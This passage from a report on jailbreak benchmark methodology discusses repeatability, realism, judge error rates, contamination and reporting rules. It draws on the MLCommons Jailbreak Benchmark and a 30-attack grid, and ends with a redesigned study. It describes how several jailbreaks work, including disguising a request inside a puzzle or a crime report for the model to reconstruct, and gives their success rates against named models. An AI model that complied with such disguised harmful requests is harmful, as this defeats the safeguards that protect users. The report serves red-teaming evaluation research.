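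| Benchmark that keeps adding attacks | Reliance on attacks that no longer work | Continual upkeep. Scores from different editions are not comparable unless someone reruns the old attacks. |
| Held-back prompts | Training on the test | Outsiders have to trust whoever holds the prompts. |
| Saved raw responses | Dependence on one judge, and loss of the evidence when a model disappears | Secure storage for harmful text. Saved responses reveal nothing about new attacks. |
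| Open-weight model tested beside the hosted one | The lack of any part that others can rerun | Extra calls for each added model. The result may not carry over to the hosted model. |
| Adaptive or human attackers with a fixed budget | Attacks that ignore the target's replies | Time and money. Others can repeat the rules but will get different attacks. |
| Dated results | Old rates quoted as current ones | Almost nothing, but the figures soon lose their practical value. |

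Prompts are hard to keep secret when testing hosted models, because sending a prompt to the model reveals it to the provider. Maple and colleagues cite control over data retention as one reason for excluding these models. A team could publish a random half of its prompts and hold back the rest. If later versions of a model improved much more on the published half, the likely explanation would be that they had been trained on those prompts. The comparison would fail if the provider had also trained on the held-back prompts from its own logs.

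Saving the responses is easy and can keep a study useful after its models are withdrawn. By August 2026, the service that Sarkar used had withdrawn ten of the 15 models named in the study, but Sarkar still had 293 raw outputs and could run a new check on whether the items that models reported copying from a prompt were really marked there. About one in five was not. Sarkar says that half of the paper would have been unfalsifiable with only summary tables. The software began saving outputs partway through the study, so the later analysis lacked one model's original outputs. Researchers also need to record which run each result came from. Sarkar had measured some prompts more than once, and two reasonable rules for combining the runs gave different results for four of the eight models.

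A log should include the responses that an attack discarded. Nguyen and colleagues point out that comparing judges fairly requires them to score the same saved responses. If the log holds only the response that one judge scored highest, a second judge cannot select a different one.

A stored open-weight model can serve as a control for changes to a hosted one, but researchers can't assume that the two behave alike. Evertz and colleagues call that assumption the surrogate fallacy. Fang and colleagues tested an attack called JAIL-CON-CIT, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, a hosted OpenAI model, but on no requests to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company.

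A second team can repeat the conditions of an adaptive attack by allowing the same number of responses, showing the attacker the same kind of information after each one, and having the same model or people write the next attempt. The team would produce different prompts but might get a similar success rate.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from October 2026, combines several of these remedies. Maple and colleagues sorted known jailbreaks by how they work, into eight categories with 17 subtypes. They took 12 existing attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, with at least one from each category. They later dropped the only attack in one category because their judge could not handle it, so the results cover 11 attacks in seven categories.

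Most jailbreaks have adjustable settings. The team tried the documented settings on about 15 development prompts against three models, had people and language models assess the responses, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. It left those prompts out of the scored test, since otherwise the settings would have partly fitted the test items and made the published rates too high. With so few prompts, chance may have decided which settings looked best, but a poor choice would make the scored rates too low.

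The scored test has 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. To find them, the team sent about 12,000 prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. For each kind of harm, it then took the 75 remaining prompts that the most models had answered safely, and two people picked 24 clear, direct ones. Most models therefore refuse these requests, and a few answer them. This leaves many refusals for an attack to overcome, but rates measured on these requests cannot be used to estimate how often real users' harmful requests succeed.

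The judge is a series of language-model steps that check for a refusal, decode any disguised text, and give the response two scores from 0 to 2. One score is for treating the harmful act as acceptable, and the other is for providing usable help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. The team compared the judge with human labels on 859 responses. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

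Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark's own responses. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses, and a larger share of unsafe ones, would flag at least 37.9% of any model's responses. This judge flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to attacks. The 859 labelled responses, which came from only 15 requests, were probably harder to classify than the scored ones. A single person labelled all but the first 40. Correcting the published rates for the judge's errors would require someone to label a random sample of the scored responses.

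MLCommons also had a rule against testing any model that had helped to create the attacks, tune them or judge the responses, since an attack tuned on a model may work unusually well against it. The team did not follow this rule for one of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo. It had used that model to choose the attacks' settings, and had used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has the same parameters at higher precision, to write prompts for one attack.

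One of the tested models also wrote the prompts for one of the 11 attacks. Maple and colleagues noticed this overlap after the tests and kept both the model and the attack. They calculate that removing the attack would lower the model's unsafe-response rate under attack, R, by at most (1 − R) ÷ 10, or 7 percentage points if R were 30%. They say the model's grade would not change. But this limit covers only that one attack. The choice of settings may have made all 11 attacks work better against this model, and nobody has measured that effect.

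For version 1.1, MLCommons plans to record every model used to build attacks or judge responses, and to check candidates against the list by checkpoint instead of by name before testing. Matching by checkpoint would have caught the renamed copy. The team used the Turbo version for tuning under its own name, so matching by name would have been enough to catch it. Neither check would exclude close relatives of the listed models. For example, the team tuned its attacks on Gemma 2 and tested two later Gemma models, which may share some of Gemma 2's weaknesses.

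The benchmark depended on hosted services even for open-weight models. The team ran these models through a commercial host, Together AI, which changed its offering shortly after the models were chosen. As a result, two of the ten chosen models could not complete the test. Another team could still download those two, which would not be possible with a withdrawn proprietary model.

MLCommons publishes the categories, scoring rules and overall results, but withholds the names of the attacks, the finished prompts, the code and the judge's components. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the withheld material under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. The 264 plain requests come from a public practice set, so developers could already have trained on their original wording. MLCommons intends to draw future requests from a private set.

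Changes between versions have also made progress hard to measure. Attacks raised the unsafe-response rate of text models by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5, from 2025, and by 7.57 points in version 1.0. Models may have become safer, but MLCommons had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as an improvement. Running some of the old attacks on the new models, and using the same judge to score the old and new responses, would have given a comparable figure.

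The benchmark leaves out several kinds of realism. Each attack is a single text message written in advance, so the benchmark doesn't cover long conversations, images, tools, agents, or attackers who revise a prompt after a refusal. It also doesn't include any provider's live product. An espionage campaign like GTG-1002's falls outside its scope in almost all of these ways.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

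Fang and colleagues make nearly the opposite choices. They publish their code, include hosted models, and aim to keep adding attacks. Their system takes an average of 28 minutes to turn a paper into a working attack, which removes much of the usual work of keeping a benchmark current. Their standard comparison of 30 attacks on ten models, described earlier, uses AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge, and six of the ten models are hosted.

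The grid shows why the number of attacks matters. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, and the average success rate was only 9%. But Mousetrap, which makes the model work through a puzzle to recover the request, succeeded 82% of the time. RTS-Attack, which hides the request in a crime report, succeeded 51% of the time. A benchmark of five attacks picked at random from the 30 would omit both about 69% of the time, and the model would then look much safer than it is.

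MLCommons tested the same model and found that attacks raised its unsafe-response rate by only 3.3 points. Because the attacks are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the model resisted attacks like Mousetrap or never faced one. Anyone can see which attacks are in the open grid, so developers can train against them. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that working code makes known jailbreaks easier to misuse.

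The grid will be harder to repeat than to extend, because OpenAI and Anthropic can change or withdraw the six hosted models, and the judge is hosted too. The software saves a record of every attempt, so a later team could rescore old and new responses with one stored judge. Fang and colleagues propose numbered releases, with tests to keep results comparable over time, but have not yet built them.

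The grid is no more realistic than MLCommons's test in some respects, because it uses AdvBench's blunt requests and covers only text. But it includes attacks that revise their prompts based on the target's replies, and some that run over several turns.

### What authors can report and reviewers can check

Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting rules that would make many of these limits visible. For a hosted model, authors should give the exact version, how they accessed it, and the date. For an open-weight model, they should give the repository, the commit, and any further training. They should also describe the prompt format, quantisation, generation settings, and any output processing.

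Under the rules, if a language model acts as the judge, people should check a statistically meaningful sample of its labels and, where relevant, report how often they agree with each other. Authors should limit their claims to the models they tested, unless they have tested a varied and representative set. Other rules cover whether test data was public before the model's training cutoff, how often inputs exceeded the length limit, and whether the model might be relying on shortcuts.

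These rules take little effort to follow, and the survey of 72 papers suggests that many authors need them. A jailbreak study should also report the response budget, which Nguyen and colleagues want researchers to match between attacks. But complete reporting can't make a test realistic, because authors could follow every rule and still test one fixed prompt on an obsolete model.

Many leading security conferences also offer optional artifact evaluation, in which reviewers examine a paper's code, data and instructions. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers can award badges for code that is available, that runs, or that produces the claimed results. It cites an audit by Olszewski and colleagues of 744 AI papers published at four top security conferences from 2013 to 2022. Only 298 of the papers came with artifacts, and only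 20% of the code the auditors tested gave the published results.

A reviewer can run the whole experiment on a stored model, but a hosted model allows only some of it to be checked. The reviewer can confirm that the code works, that it requests the stated snapshot, and that the saved responses give the published count. Running the test again produces new responses from whatever the provider is serving that week. A different rate may be due to chance, an omitted setting or a change to the service. If the rate is the same, a badge for reproducing the result is good evidence for that week but can't guarantee a match a year later.

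A reviewer also can't prove that the saved responses came from the named model. Even Sarkar, who sent the original requests, could not verify which parameters the service used to answer them. A provider could help by signing each response with a record of the model version, though users would still have to trust that record.

Rerunning a study's code often doesn't reveal faults in its design. Heye and colleagues cite a biased sample, an unrealistically high share of attacks in the test data, and an evaluation confined to the laboratory. They built a tool that looks for such faults in a paper's text and report an F1 above 0.92 for seven common ones, but the labelled dataset contains only 30 papers. The badges they describe don't cover which attackers a test represents. A human reviewer could ask this and withhold a badge for realism if the authors have no answer.

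### The 50-request study, redesigned

The hypothetical team made 50 calls to a hosted model and 50 to a judge. It can make the study more repeatable and more realistic by expanding it and designing some parts for repeatability and others for realism.

The study starts with 200 harmful requests from the logs of a live service, taking one per user and removing near-duplicates. This sample is about large enough to detect a 10-point effect in a paired test. The study sets aside another 20 requests for tuning and never scores them. It tests two dated snapshots of the hosted model and one stored open-weight model, recording the commit, precision and software.

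Each model receives every request in its original wording and in the template, and gives ten responses to each version. For 50 requests chosen at random, the team draws 40 more responses to each version, for a total of 50. In an adaptive arm, an attacking model gets the same budget of 50 responses for each of those requests, and rewrites its prompt after every refusal. It never sees the final judge's scores, so it can't learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. The largest possible number of calls is:

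| Part | Calculation | Target model | Attacking model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and template, ten responses | 200 × 2 × 10 × 3 models | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Forty more responses | 50 × 2 × 40 × 3 models | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Adaptive arm | 50 × 50 × 3 models | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Total | | 31,500 | 7,500 | 31,500 |

The total is 70,500 calls, excluding tuning. A smaller team could make a third fewer calls by dropping one hosted snapshot, but it could not then compare versions.

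People also have to check the judge. For each of the nine combinations of model and method (plain, template and adaptive), two people read 50 random responses that the judge counted as successes and 50 that it counted as failures, or all of them if there are fewer. They also read the judge's highest-scored response to each of the 50 requests with the larger budget. That makes at most 1,350 responses, or 90 hours of work if each person spends two minutes on each response. The random samples show how often the judge is wrong for each model and method. The highest-scored responses give a minimum for the success rate over 50 tries, because a person has confirmed every success among them.

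The team saves every prompt and response with its date, settings and model identifier. It publishes the logs for half of the requests, after removing personal details and dangerous instructions, and lets approved reviewers see the rest. Each part then supports a different claim:

| Part | Claim it supports | Claim that remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and template versions of 200 requests | How much the template changed the success rate for requests from these logs on these dates, to within about 7 points | The same effect for another template or another service's users |
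| Two hosted snapshots | Whether the template's effect differed greatly between them | Anything about later versions |
| Open-weight model | A rate that another team can check by rerunning the test | Similar behaviour by the hosted model |
| Adaptive arm | Whether rewriting beats repeating the template with the same budget, if the gap is about 20 points or more | The success rate of skilled people or of attackers with more tries |
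| Human readings | That the model produced particular harmful responses, and roughly how often the judge is wrong | How much harm those responses would cause |
| Raw logs | A recount by any later judge | Proof of which parameters produced the responses |

The design still does not measure how often attackers succeed against the bank's chatbot. With the bank's permission, the team could also run the adaptive arm on that chatbot, with the filters and account limits switched on. Fifty requests with 50 tries each would require 2,500 calls each to the chatbot, the attacking model and the judge. If the bank blocked the team's account after the third refusal, the team would record that as a result. This test would be the most realistic part of the study and the hardest to repeat, but it would still use the team's attacker instead of the people who actually attack the bank.
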